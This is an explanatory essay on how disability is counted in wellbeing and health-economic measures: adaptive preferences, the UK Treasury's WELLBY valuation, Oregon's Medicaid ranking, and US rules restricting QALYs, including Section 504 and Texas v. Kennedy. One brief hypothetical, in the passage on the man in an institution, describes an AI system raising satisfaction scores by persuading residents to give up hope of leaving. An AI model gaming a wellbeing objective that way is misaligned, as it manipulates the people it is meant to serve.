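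Newborn babies are a harder case for the mere-difference view, because they have no language, career or friendships to lose. Ness and Barclay concede that transition costs don't help here. Barnes relies on non-interference instead. But as *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability* explains her position, that principle would rule out altering a foetus to prevent a disability as well as to cause one. Barnes says other defenders of the view needn't share her opinion about removing disability.

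Ness and Barclay argue instead that prejudice will make a disabled child's life harder, and that this is often reason enough not to cause the disability. They also deny that parents must always give a child the highest possible wellbeing, so they accept that causing a disability in a baby would not always be wrong. Many readers will find that harder to believe than the claim that hearing is a modest benefit.

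Pain is a further difficulty. *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability* describes a baby who died after twelve weeks of agony from a genetic skin disease. The condition caused the pain, not any transition into disability. But in *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes allows that disability may often or always cause some harm, and that it makes some people's lives worse, depending on what else their lives contain. In a later reply to critics, she adds that it seems wrong to call poor health just as good as vibrant health.

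The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers in both camps accept that the effect of disability varies enormously from person to person, and some who deny that disability is harmful grant that it is more likely than not to make a life somewhat worse. This would give the sceptic about testimony the missing premise, but only in a weak form. If disability lowers wellbeing a little on average and raises it for some people, a planner can't infer that any particular contented person is mistaken.

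### What makes a preference suspect

The widows' case shows that people's contentment sometimes shouldn't determine what they receive. A planner therefore needs a way to recognise such cases and must apply it equally to everyone, including people who have emigrated or had children, since they adapt too.

Elster's criterion, which is based on how a preference formed, applies to too many people, as the opera stars show, and misses some it should include. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that a widow may deliberately go hungry because she cares more about her children's health than her own or expects them to look after her later. Her reasoning may be sound, but it's still unjust that she is hungry.

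Begon concludes that the term "adaptive preference" covers two different faults. A preference may be a poor guide to the person's own interests, so that they would be better off if they dropped it and got what they now reject. Or it may be a poor guide to what they and others are entitled to. Either fault can occur without the other:

| | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to what people are owed? |
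|---|---|---|
| The fox who rejects the grapes | Yes | No, since nobody owes him grapes |
| The widow who feeds her children first | No | Yes |
| The kidnap victim who doesn't want to be freed | Yes | Yes |

To detect the second fault, Begon asks whether the person had the opportunity they reject. A monk who gave up comfort had alternatives, so his preference counts. But if a woman has never been able to earn money, her indifference to earning doesn't show that it is unimportant. Nussbaum wants people to value what is on her list, so only those who already agree with the list get to help write it. Begon avoids this circularity by requiring only that people have had the opportunity.

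People who have always lived with constant pain or severe paralysis can never pass Begon's test, because these conditions permanently remove some opportunities. Begon accepts this because failing the test stops them only from vetoing what everyone else is owed, and because she doubts that many of them would deny the value of moving freely or being free of pain. She insists that failing doesn't make them irrational or their lives worthless. A planner who used the test to give less weight to years of their lives would be misusing it.

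Roughly, Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. Because of the third criterion, outsiders have to talk to the person and improve their options before they can be confident that the preference is suspect.

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports this approach but argues that the word "preference" blurs the differences between beliefs, choices, desires and values. A widow who chooses to go hungry may still want food and believe she deserves it. In that case, she needs a bigger ration, and nobody has to change her beliefs or desires.

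A definition of flourishing can easily reintroduce prejudice. If it includes hearing or walking, the contentment of deaf people and wheelchair users becomes suspect again, and Barnes's first reply applies as before. The definition has to be general enough to include the ability to communicate, for example, without specifying speech.

### A deaf signer and a resident of an institution

A woman who was born deaf and who works and raises her family in sign language might turn down a cochlear implant, a device that gives a sense of sound by stimulating the hearing nerve. Unlike the fox in the fable, who rejected grapes he couldn't reach, she could have the implant, so she can't be rejecting it merely because it is unavailable. She doesn't know what hearing is like, but a criterion that required people to have tried every alternative would also disqualify hearing people who are glad not to be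 deaf.

Her refusal also doesn't conflict with basic flourishing, since she has a language, close relationships and work. Begon argues that justice doesn't require anyone to have the things deaf people necessarily miss, such as music. She accepts that a deaf person's indifference to music might be a poor guide to their own interests, but thinks this is no reason to ignore it when deciding what people are owed.

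A deaf signer's refusal of a cochlear implant is stronger evidence that her life is good than that the implant has little value. Ness and Barclay point out that people become attached to particular friends and activities, and can reasonably keep them even if they think a change would make them happier. Hardly anyone would leave a partner they love for someone who might make them slightly happier, and the signer may feel the same about the deaf community. A planner should take her word that her life is good and give each year of it full weight, but can't conclude from her refusal that an implant would be worthless to a man who lost his hearing last year and wants to go on talking to his children.

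Barnes sees nothing wrong with spending money on cures for disabled people who want them. Begon takes a harder line, arguing that if society removed every barrier that deaf people face, nobody would be entitled to a cure for deafness. She admits that this may seem callous.

Now take a man with cerebral palsy who entered an institution at 20. For years he asked to leave, and the staff told him there was nowhere for him to go. At 45 he says he is happy there and no longer thinks about leaving. His preference looks much more like the fox's. It formed while he had no way to leave, and he has never lived in his own flat with paid help. The institution also decides when he eats, when he goes to bed and who shares his room, and it is reasonable to count control over these things as part of basic flourishing.

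The diagnosis of adaptive preference doesn't depend on his disability. It would be the same for a non-disabled man who had stopped wanting to leave a prison. He may not be fooling himself. If he really had no way out, it was sensible to stop longing for one, and his days may be as pleasant as he reports. In Begon's terms, his preference may be a good guide to his interests in his current circumstances but a poor guide to what he is owed.

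That doesn't justify moving him against his will. He may have friends in the building, and an unwanted move would itself be disruptive. It would be better to make the alternative real to him by introducing him to people who have left and letting him try a flat for a month, then asking him again. If he still prefers to stay, the planner should respect that. A decision to leave wouldn't prove that he was unhappy before.

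Until someone makes that offer, his contentment is good evidence that his life is worth extending but almost no evidence about the value of supporting people at home. A planner can't separate these two questions with a single satisfaction score. If he rates his life 8 out of 10 both in the institution and in the flat, a planner who counts only satisfaction will see no benefit in the move. That planner, or an AI system with the same objective, could also raise residents' scores by persuading them to give up hope of leaving.

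## Life satisfaction as the measure: the UK Treasury's wellbeing guidance

The man in the institution rates his own life satisfaction, even if the score misses something about him. Nobody else has to imagine having cerebral palsy and say how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. This is the main attraction of the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which helps British civil servants compare the costs and benefits of spending plans, values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

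The scores come from a question that the Office for National Statistics has asked since 2011: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Analysts compare the scores of people affected by a policy with those of similar people who weren't, ideally in a randomised trial, rather than asking people how much the policy changed their answer. In one of the guidance's examples, a programme raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, so each participant's benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year.

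### Where the £13,000 comes from

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) derives the price from two estimates. The lower one starts from the government's value for a QALY, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report a satisfaction of about 8 on average, and the paper assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY therefore covers seven points:

£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

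The higher estimate uses the link between income and satisfaction. The economist Daniel Fujiwara found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, with a coefficient of 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale. On that relationship, the price of a point is a person's income divided by the coefficient. For average earnings, this gives:

£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

The Treasury rounded these to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint. The WELLBY was supposed to avoid health weights, but one end of its price range still comes from the QALY. Although it doesn't use the weight of any particular condition, the discussion paper says the price of a WELLBY should change whenever the price of a QALY does.

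The Treasury doesn't seem to have revised the guidance since 2021. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the February edition of its main manual on spending decisions, keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for its value. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records that on 23 June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. Reeves cited the 2021 text and the new Green Book, and announced no revision. There may be additions to the guidance, though. Contracts Finder (2026), the government's procurement site, lists a £75,300 research contract, due to end in March 2026, to put money values on a set of social and community benefits.

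### Three ways to spend the same money

Suppose three people have the same disability, with a quality weight of 0.60, and each rates their life at 5. A council and a hospital could together pay for one of three things, all at the same cost:

- Personal assistance for ten years. The first person chooses who helps them and when, and their satisfaction rises to 7. They have slightly less trouble with usual activities, so their quality weight rises to 0.65.
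- A cure that lasts for the ten years the second person has left. Their quality weight rises to 0.90 and their satisfaction to 6, because they had already adjusted to much of the disability.
- A treatment that gives the third person, who would otherwise die now, six more years in their present condition.

| | Personal assistance | Cure | Life extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
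| WELLBYs, if 1 is as bad as being dead | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| WELLBYs, if 2 is as bad as being dead | 20 | 10 | 18 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much can depend on the measure. Personal assistance ranks last by a wide margin in QALYs but above the cure in WELLBYs. The Department of Health and Social Care values a QALY at £70,000, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). The assistance is worth £35,000 at that rate and £260,000 at £13,000 per WELLBY, before discounting future years.

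The last two rows differ only in the zero point, the level of satisfaction at which living is no better than being dead. It makes no difference to the value of assistance, because raising someone from 5 to 7 is a gain of two points wherever the zero is. But it decides the value of extending a life:

WELLBYs from a longer life = added years × (satisfaction − zero point)

The treatment scores 6 × 4 = 24 and comes first if the zero point is 1, but scores 6 × 3 = 18 and comes second if the zero point is 2. For someone who rates their life at 2, more years of life have value only if the zero point is 1. Anyone who answers 0 counts as better off dead in both cases.

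The evidence for any particular zero point is thin. The discussion paper cites work that puts it at about 2, including a small British study whose respondents found the bottom of the scale hard to imagine. The Treasury thought 2 might be too high, since many more people score 2 or lower than take their own lives. It settled on 1 but called the matter uncertain. Suicide is a poor test, however, because people can have reasons to stay alive that have little to do with satisfaction, such as their children or their religion. Asking people with low scores whether they want to go on living would be more informative. Even then, two people who both score 2 might differ on whether they are glad to be alive, so no single zero point would suit both.

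In practice the Treasury mostly avoids the problem. It tells analysts to keep using any agreed method for valuing an effect, and there is one for health. The Green Book values longer life with a standard price per life year, or with QALYs if quality of life changes too. The zero point therefore affects official calculations mainly through the price of a WELLBY, whose lower estimate would be about £11,700 if the zero were 2. A charity or an AI system that used WELLBYs for everything would have to choose a zero point and apply it to people's lives.

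### What changes when people rate their own lives

When life satisfaction is the measure, other people's fear of a condition no longer lowers the score of someone who has it. According to the discussion paper, people who call their health "very bad" rate their lives at about 5 on average, well above either zero point. In the new British value set, by contrast, the worst EQ-5D state scores below being dead. Most people in very bad health are not in the worst state the questionnaire can describe, but their ratings don't support the idea that very bad health generally makes life worse than death.

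Experience can also reveal harms that forecasts understate. The guidance reports a study for the water company Anglian Water, in which the satisfaction scores of people whose homes had flooded with sewage implied a loss of £145,220 per property. A survey about the risk of such a flood produced an estimate of £101,500. Part of the gap may arise because the survey concerned a risk rather than an actual flood.

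Satisfaction scores also capture benefits that a health questionnaire leaves out, such as relief from loneliness or more control over one's day. They can count benefits to family members too. If the first person's sister had been providing the care, and her satisfaction rose by one point once the assistant took over, the scheme would gain another 10 WELLBYs.

Double jeopardy remains, though in a milder form. Oswald and Powdthavee found a lasting loss of 0.41 points on their scale for severe disability, which is about 0.64 points on the 0 to 10 scale using the Treasury's conversion factor of 11/7. If the non-disabled liver patient is at 8, the disabled one is at 7.36 and the zero point is 1, ten more years are worth 70 WELLBYs for the first and 63.6 for the second. The gap is smaller than a weight of 0.8 would produce, but a hospital that maximises WELLBYs still lets the disabled patient die.

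The hospital could use each patient's own life satisfaction score instead of an average. A contented man with paraplegia would then come before an unhappy man without a disability, so disability alone would not lower a patient's priority. But unhappy patients would get lower priority, including those who are depressed or bereaved. The guidance lists long-term illness or disability, unemployment and having nobody to rely on among the factors associated with the lowest wellbeing, so many disabled people would still lose out.

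Adaptation, which the panel studies found to be partial, creates a different problem. A wheelchair user whose local station has no lift might be furious for a year or two, then stop trying to travel by train, and her satisfaction would return to 7. If the railway then installed a lift, her score might rise to 7.5 for a year before she got used to that too. An evaluation would value the lift at half a WELLBY, or £6,500, even though she could now travel wherever her neighbours can.

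Under the Treasury's guidance, analysts should allow for adaptation when they estimate how long a benefit lasts. This is sensible for predicting satisfaction, but it favours changes that people keep noticing. According to the guidance, people adapt little to situations that regularly draw their attention. A lift that breaks down every week may therefore keep lowering a passenger's satisfaction score, while a journey she has given up may not affect it.

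Some people never give a score. The main survey samples more than 300,000 adults a year but leaves out care homes, prisons and other communal establishments. The man in the institution would probably not be asked, but if he moved to a flat, he could enter the national average. Others live at home but can't answer an abstract question about their lives, perhaps because of dementia or a severe intellectual disability. The guidance tells evaluators to choose measures that suit such groups, and mentions a project in which people with communication difficulties after a stroke or brain injury express their feelings through colours and sensations. But it sets a standard monetary value only for changes in life satisfaction, so a benefit expressed only through colours and sensations has no agreed value in pounds.

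### Whether the points can be added up

Adding WELLBYs assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a one-point rise is worth the same to everybody. The guidance states both assumptions. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, object that researchers seldom justify either one, and that the scale has no natural unit to make one person's point equal to another's.

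Supporters reply that a numbered scale encourages people to treat the steps as equal, and that people can guess each other's scores reasonably well. Cooper and colleagues answer that steps can look equal without mattering equally. To measure how much each step matters, they asked 300 people in Britain to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, either for themselves in a medical setting or for a whole society. For most participants, each further point of satisfaction mattered less than the one before. They also disliked inequality between people more than risk to themselves, whatever their politics.

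If those preferences guided policy, an extra point of life satisfaction would count for more when it went to someone with a low score. The Treasury gives it the same value whoever receives it. The discussion paper defends this approach as fair because a person's income doesn't affect how much their gain counts, but acknowledges that the approach gives no extra weight to people who start with low scores.

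A curve of this kind would also narrow the gap in life-saving cases. On a square-root curve with 1 as the zero point, a year at a satisfaction of 5 would be worth √(4/7), or 76%, of a year at 8, compared with 57% on a linear scale. But raising someone from 5 to 8 would then be worth only 24% of a year at 8, down from 43%. The two percentages still add up to 100%, as they do in the QALY Trap.

A weakness of the experiment is that participants learned the bottom of the scale from an outsider's picture of disability, in which impairment, isolation and poverty occur together. As a check on how they used the scale, participants had to guess the satisfaction of five imaginary people. The worst-off was physically unable to work or play sport, always lonely and often short of money.

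The comparability problem also makes WELLBYs less reliable for deciding whose life to extend than for comparing ways to improve people's lives. Suppose a disabled woman rates her life satisfaction at 7 where another person with an equally good life would say 6. If she always answers one point high, the error disappears when an evaluator subtracts her score before a scheme from her score after it. But the error remains when a planner values extra years of her life, because the planner compares her score with a zero point that came from other people.

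### Indices and capabilities

A government could avoid asking anybody how satisfied they are. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes for most countries, combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. It puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the cube root of their product:

HDI = ∛(health × education × income)

A year of a disabled person's life adds as much to life expectancy as a year of anyone else's, so the index applies no disability weight. But its averages can hide the exclusion of disabled people. If 95 children get 12 years of schooling and five disabled children get none, the average is 11.4 years, the same as if all 100 had received 11.4. The index's designers also chose to count health, education and income equally, and better personal assistance would hardly affect any of the three.

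Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on people's real opportunities, captures the benefit of the railway station's lift better than a satisfaction score does. The wheelchair user couldn't travel by train before the lift was installed, and now she can, however she feels about it. The approach also takes into account that she may need more money than her neighbour to get about equally well. And because an inspector can check for a lift without a survey, the approach can cover people who are unable to answer one.

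Measuring capabilities still requires someone to decide how much mobility, say, should count relative to friendship. ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire, asks adults about five capabilities, including attachment and autonomy, and converts the answers into a single score using values from a sample of the general public. When disabled people report their own capabilities, the weight given to each answer therefore comes mostly from non-disabled people.

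### Wellbeing as an aim for AI

Cooper and colleagues suggest that their curves could help align AI with human values. An AI system that used them would rely on people's own satisfaction scores but weight each point according to the public's choices. The researchers matched their participants to the British population by age, sex and party support, but not by disability, so the curves could differ from those disabled people would choose.

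IEEE 7010, a standard published in 2020 by the engineering association IEEE, has been described as the current best practice for wellbeing in AI. It recommends that developers use a range of wellbeing indicators to assess how a system affects people, including people's own reports and outside measures such as income, and that they consult both users and others whom the system affects. Keeping the indicators separate is an advantage, since a rise in average satisfaction can't cancel out a loss of access for disabled people. But a developer who surveys only existing users will miss anyone who couldn't use the product. For example, a travel-booking assistant that doesn't work with a screen reader could have very satisfied customers but hardly any blind ones. If the developer later trains the system on these indicators, someone will also have to combine them or decide which takes priority.

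In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that AI development should aim to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn against treating wellbeing as "a single objective to maximize", and would have individuals and communities decide what a system should help them achieve. A deaf signer could then ask for help with her career and friendships without the system treating her deafness as a problem to solve.

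That answers the question of whose reports to use better than any average can, but it depends on who counts as the user. If a care home buys the system, its manager might set the goals, and a quiet, compliant resident could look like a success. A community can also overlook its disabled members when it chooses goals for everyone. Laukkonen and colleagues note that current research on flourishing includes physical health alongside life satisfaction, purpose and close relationships. A developer who turned that list into a default score would again give a person with an impairment a lower score, however good she said her life was.

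People who can't state their goals are the hardest case for a plan that relies on users to set them. Laukkonen and colleagues mention neuroscientists who are trying to define flourishing by patterns of brain activity, which might one day give some indication of how a person who can't speak is doing. But researchers would first have to learn which patterns go with a good life, presumably from people who can report how their own lives are going.

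## United States law on disability and cost-effectiveness, from Oregon to Section 504

The British government tells its analysts which measures of health and wellbeing to use, while American lawmakers have more often told agencies which ones they may not use. The American argument over these measures began with a list of treatments that Oregon drew up around 1990.

### Oregon's ranked list

Medicaid is the American health programme for people on low incomes, funded jointly by the federal government and the states. Oregon wanted to cover more people and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. In 1989 its legislature created a commission of five physicians, a nurse, a social worker and four representatives of buyers and users of health care. The commission would rank treatments from most to least important, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go.

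DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007), recount the first attempt, which both of them worked on as state officials. The commission divided medicine into thousands of pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as cirrhosis of the liver and a transplant. It asked hundreds of specialists how patients would probably fare with each treatment and without it. Then it ranked the pairs by what a year of healthy life would cost:

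cost per well-year = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality weight × years the gain lasts)

A well-year is another name for a QALY. To weight health states, the commission adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale, a Californian questionnaire. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the scale starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for a symptom and for each limit on a person's activities. The Californian version subtracts 0.333 for a paralysed limb, 0.060 for using a wheelchair without help and 0.101 for wearing glasses. A woman with paralysed legs who uses a wheelchair without help and has no other limitation would therefore score 0.607.

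Oregon wanted its own residents' opinions, so in early 1990 interviewers made about 4,500 telephone calls and completed 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated six limits on daily functioning and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). They had to imagine that each problem was permanent and the only one they had. They didn't have to say what they would give up to avoid it, as people do in a time trade-off.

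The resulting ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as a crooked bite from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious conditions. For example, a $100 treatment that adds 0.05 to a child's quality weight for ten years would cost $200 per well-year. A $50,000 operation that gives a dying patient ten healthy years would cost $5,000 per well-year, so it would rank far lower. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

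The commission dropped the formula and sorted the pairs into 17 categories, which it ranked mainly by what the public had told it. Treatments that save someone from sudden death with full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that save someone from sudden death without full recovery third. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost, and the commissioners then moved some of them by hand. The new method did not use QALYs, but it still ranked saving a life lower if the patient would be left disabled.

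### The refusal of 1992

Oregon needed permission from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to change its Medicaid programme. HHS refused in August 1992, a month after the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) came into force. It told Oregon's governor there was considerable evidence that the list assumed a disabled person's life was worth less than a non-disabled person's (HHS 1992).

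HHS's main evidence was the telephone survey, which it said "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". The commission had acknowledged in its own report that people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than people who hadn't did. Oregon's lawyers didn't deny that this bias had affected the ranking, but argued that the effect was limited. HHS answered with the state's own figures. Replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, more than 50 by at least 50, and one by 161.

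Those figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Replacing every answer with the same number removes respondents' accurate judgments along with their prejudices, so it measures the influence of the whole survey, not of bias alone. A survey of disabled people would also have moved services up and down the list. The congressional study concluded that net benefit, which was calculated using the survey's weights, had little effect on the final order. But HHS had a good point about the cut-off, because a treatment near the line where a state stops paying can lose its funding by moving only a few places.

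HHS also objected to the changes commissioners had made by hand to reflect "quality of life" and "ability to function", and it questioned two exclusions. Oregon would pay for a liver transplant for most patients with cirrhosis (line 366), but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol (line 690). HHS found no medical reason for the difference and suggested asking for evidence that the patient had enough support to get through rehabilitation, as Medicare did. The other exclusion was life support for extremely small babies born before 23 weeks.

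Defenders of the list can reply that HHS mistook a comparison of treatments for a judgement of persons. Oregon ranked treatments, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis was on the same line as anyone else with appendicitis, and a low weight for paralysis made preventing paralysis more worthwhile. A commenter on a later rule made the same argument, writing that the aim is not to value individuals' lives but to "estimate the value of treatments that may extend life" (HHS 2024).

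The reply is convincing for treatments that prevent or cure a disability. It doesn't work for treatments that save a life but leave the patient disabled, because their value depends on the value of the years they add. On the Californian weights, each year added by an operation counts as 0.607 if the patient is left paralysed and 1 if the patient recovers fully.

The commissioners didn't think their method was biased, but they reluctantly agreed to change it so that more people could get coverage. They removed everything that came from the telephone survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the federal government considered only two objective factors safe, namely whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* reports that the Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 and asked for further changes, based on a Justice Department opinion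 from that January.

Since the commissioners could no longer use most measures of health outcomes, they relied more on their own judgement, and much of what the public had told them got into the final list that way. This may have been fairer, but it's hard to know, because nobody could calculate how far a commissioner's opinion had moved each service, as HHS could for the survey. Healthy life years returned in 2006, when the commission revised its method. It scored each condition from 0 to 10 for its effect on them and added points for conditions that affect vulnerable groups.

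### Limits on QALYs in federal statutes

Congress first restricted QALYs by name in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The act set up the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to fund comparisons of treatments, but barred it from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what care is cost-effective or recommended. It also barred the Secretary of Health and Human Services from using such a threshold to determine coverage, payment or incentive programmes in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people. Both bans also cover any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability" (quoted in AAFA, 2023).

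As worded, this restricts the use of thresholds, and it applies to one institute and one insurance scheme. It doesn't stop a state from using QALYs in Medicaid or a private insurer from using them to choose which drugs to cover. ICER, which is independent of the government, has continued to publish costs per QALY.

The National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the president and Congress, criticised those wider uses in a 2019 report. It objected that public and private insurers were using QALYs to hold down costs, and that QALYs give a lower value to treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic conditions. The council did not oppose all such measures, and in a 2022 brief it described six alternatives, including the evLY and health years in total. DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), a paper from a disability-rights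 legal group, goes further and argues that using the QALY is unlawful even when it is presented alongside the evLY, as ICER does.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of certain drugs. In those negotiations, Medicare may not use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. This limit is narrower than the 2010 limit because it applies only to drug price negotiations, but it protects more groups and covers any such use of evidence, whether or not there is a threshold.

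### The 2024 rule on value assessment

Neither statute affected most of the bodies that decide what disabled Americans can get. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies to many more of them, because it prohibits disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. In May 2024, HHS updated its Section 504 regulations and added a provision on value assessment, 45 CFR 84.57.

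The provision, *Value assessment methods* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to anyone who receives HHS funding, including state Medicaid agencies. Recipients may not deny disabled people an equal opportunity to get a service by relying on a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The ban covers decisions about who is eligible, who gets a referral and on what terms. A state can't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor to do the calculation. In an example from an HHS fact sheet, whoever draws up an insurer's list of approved drugs may not use a method that values extending the lives of people with cystic fibrosis less than extending other people's lives.

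The rule restricts how people use a measure and doesn't ban any measure by name. HHS (2024) answers questions about many possible uses, though it warns that the result always depends on the context:

| What a body with HHS funding does | Likely position under 45 CFR 84.57 |
|---|---|
| Carries out academic research with QALYs | Lawful |
| Uses QALYs to value a drug that improves life without lengthening it | Lawful |
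| Uses evLYs to value a drug that lengthens life | Lawful |
| Sets a price with QALYs that give disabled patients' added years a lower weight | Could be unlawful |
| Combines those QALYs with other factors that favour disabled patients | Could still be unlawful |

The drug in the earlier example gains 3.1 evLYs or 2.8 QALYs. At $100,000 per unit, a study might report a fair price of $310,000 using evLYs and $280,000 using QALYs. HHS says a Medicaid agency could read that study and generally use the evLY price in its negotiations with the manufacturer. Using the QALY price could break the rule, because the lower figure comes from giving less value to the patient's added years.

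Many people asked HHS to forbid discounting for quality of life as well. HHS refused, saying that measures that credit a treatment for improving quality of life often benefit disabled people. In practice, the rule therefore allows separate numbers for added years and for improvements in quality of life, which avoids the QALY Trap but not the problem of Alice and Beth.

In 2024 HHS also declined to say whose ratings should determine the value of an improvement or how analysts should obtain quality weights, though in 1992 it had called Oregon's survey answers stereotypes. It did say that its ban on decisions based on stereotypes applies to quality weights. Analysts in the United States can therefore still use a public value set, even to judge how much a wheelchair user would gain from a cure, unless someone shows that a particular use of it discriminates.

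Another open question is whether the rule prohibits what Nielsen calls quantitative discrimination, where a patient gets less care because her disability leaves her fewer years to gain. The rule mentions the value of life extension but not its length. But in discussing some states' plans for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS warned that considering long-term survival can also be discriminatory, so a hospital that ranks patients by expected life years can't be sure it is complying with the law.

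### Algorithms and clinical decision-support tools

The rule covers any "measure, assessment, or tool", so it would apply to software that a Medicaid agency used to maximise QALYs. The rule is easier to apply to a written formula than to an AI system that learned from past decisions. Such a system might give less priority to extending disabled people's lives even if nobody had given it a disability weight. To detect this, an investigator would probably have to test the system with pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's disability.

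A state attorney general worried that the new provision, 45 CFR 84.57, might prevent claims about other kinds of discriminatory algorithm. HHS replied that Section 504 already prohibits disability discrimination through algorithms and AI, and that complying with the provision is no defence against a claim under another part of the rule. It said it was particularly interested in how people use these tools in medical treatment, child welfare and long-term care, but put off writing more detailed requirements until it had more information.

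A separate regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health programmes with federal funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". HHS issued it in 2024 to implement the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. The term covers AI and ordinary software that help with clinical decisions, as well as non-automated tools such as paper scoring charts. The protected characteristics are disability, race, colour, national origin, sex and age. From May 2025, the regulation also required these programmes to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use such characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

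Unlike the regulation on value assessment, this one covers discrimination of any kind, such as an AI system that underestimates pain in patients who can't speak, whether or not anyone has put a value on extending their lives. But it applies only to tools that support patient care. A model that helps a state decide which drugs to pay for might fall outside it, and Section 504 would then be the better basis for a complaint. The court case that has since removed part of the Section 504 rule did not affect 45 CFR 92.210.

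### Texas v. Kennedy

In September 2024, Texas and 16 other states sued HHS over the Section 504 rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. Becerra*. They objected to a passage accompanying the rule that said gender dysphoria could count as a disability. They also objected to the integration mandate, which required states to provide services in the most integrated setting appropriate to a disabled person's needs. The mandate would have helped someone like the man with cerebral palsy who spent years asking to leave his institution. The states didn't sue over QALYs, but they wanted the court to strike down the whole rule, which put the value-assessment provision at risk too.

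The states had also argued that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional, but dropped that claim in April 2025 after protests from disability advocates. AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026) describes how the coalition then shrank. Eight states left after HHS proposed in December 2025 to exclude gender dysphoria without a physical cause from its definition of disability. Indiana, Kansas, South Dakota and Missouri followed between May and July 2026. Advocacy groups largely credit their own campaigns for those withdrawals, though Indiana's attorney general said his state had already won what it wanted on gender dysphoria. Texas, Alaska, Florida, Louisiana and Montana stayed in.

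By then the federal government had changed its position. On 18 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that neither Section 504 nor the ADA requires states to follow an integration mandate in their treatment of mentally disabled people. HHS stopped defending the integration provisions of its rule and, on 1 September, joined the five states in asking the court to remove them (*Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026). The judge agreed on 23 September. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the government had supported integration for nearly 50 years.

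The order struck out the definition of "most integrated setting", the general duty to provide services in one, and a whole section against segregation and needless institutionalisation. It also removed the parts that applied the mandate to existing buildings, education programmes and medical equipment. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the vacated provisions, and the value-assessment provision isn't among them. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a statement by seven advocacy groups, confirms that the order doesn't affect the rest of the 2024 rule or Section 504 itself.

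45 CFR 84.57 remains in force as of December 2026, but its future is less certain. The judge dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so they can bring them again, and HHS could rewrite the provision. Enforcement also depends on HHS, which has just given up another part of the same rule without a ruling on whether that part was lawful.

### Whether bans help disabled people

Health economists object that a ban on QALYs doesn't remove the trade-offs, because the budget is no larger. Someone still has to decide which treatments to leave out, and without a published number it's harder for anyone else to challenge the decision. Oregon's experience gives this objection some support, since the commissioners partly relied on their private judgement in place of the survey. When revenues later fell, the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon shorten its list of covered treatments,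 and the state cut eligibility and payments instead. The ranking doesn't reflect the fact that people who lose coverage lose every treatment on the list.

The objection is much stronger against a ban on all such measures than against the 2024 rule, because under the rule an agency that can't use QALYs to value added years can still publish a cost per evLY and explain its decision. Being open about a discount also doesn't make it fair. If a planner announced that a year of a disabled person's life counted for 0.8 of anyone else's, disabled people would know about the discount but would still have reason to object to it.

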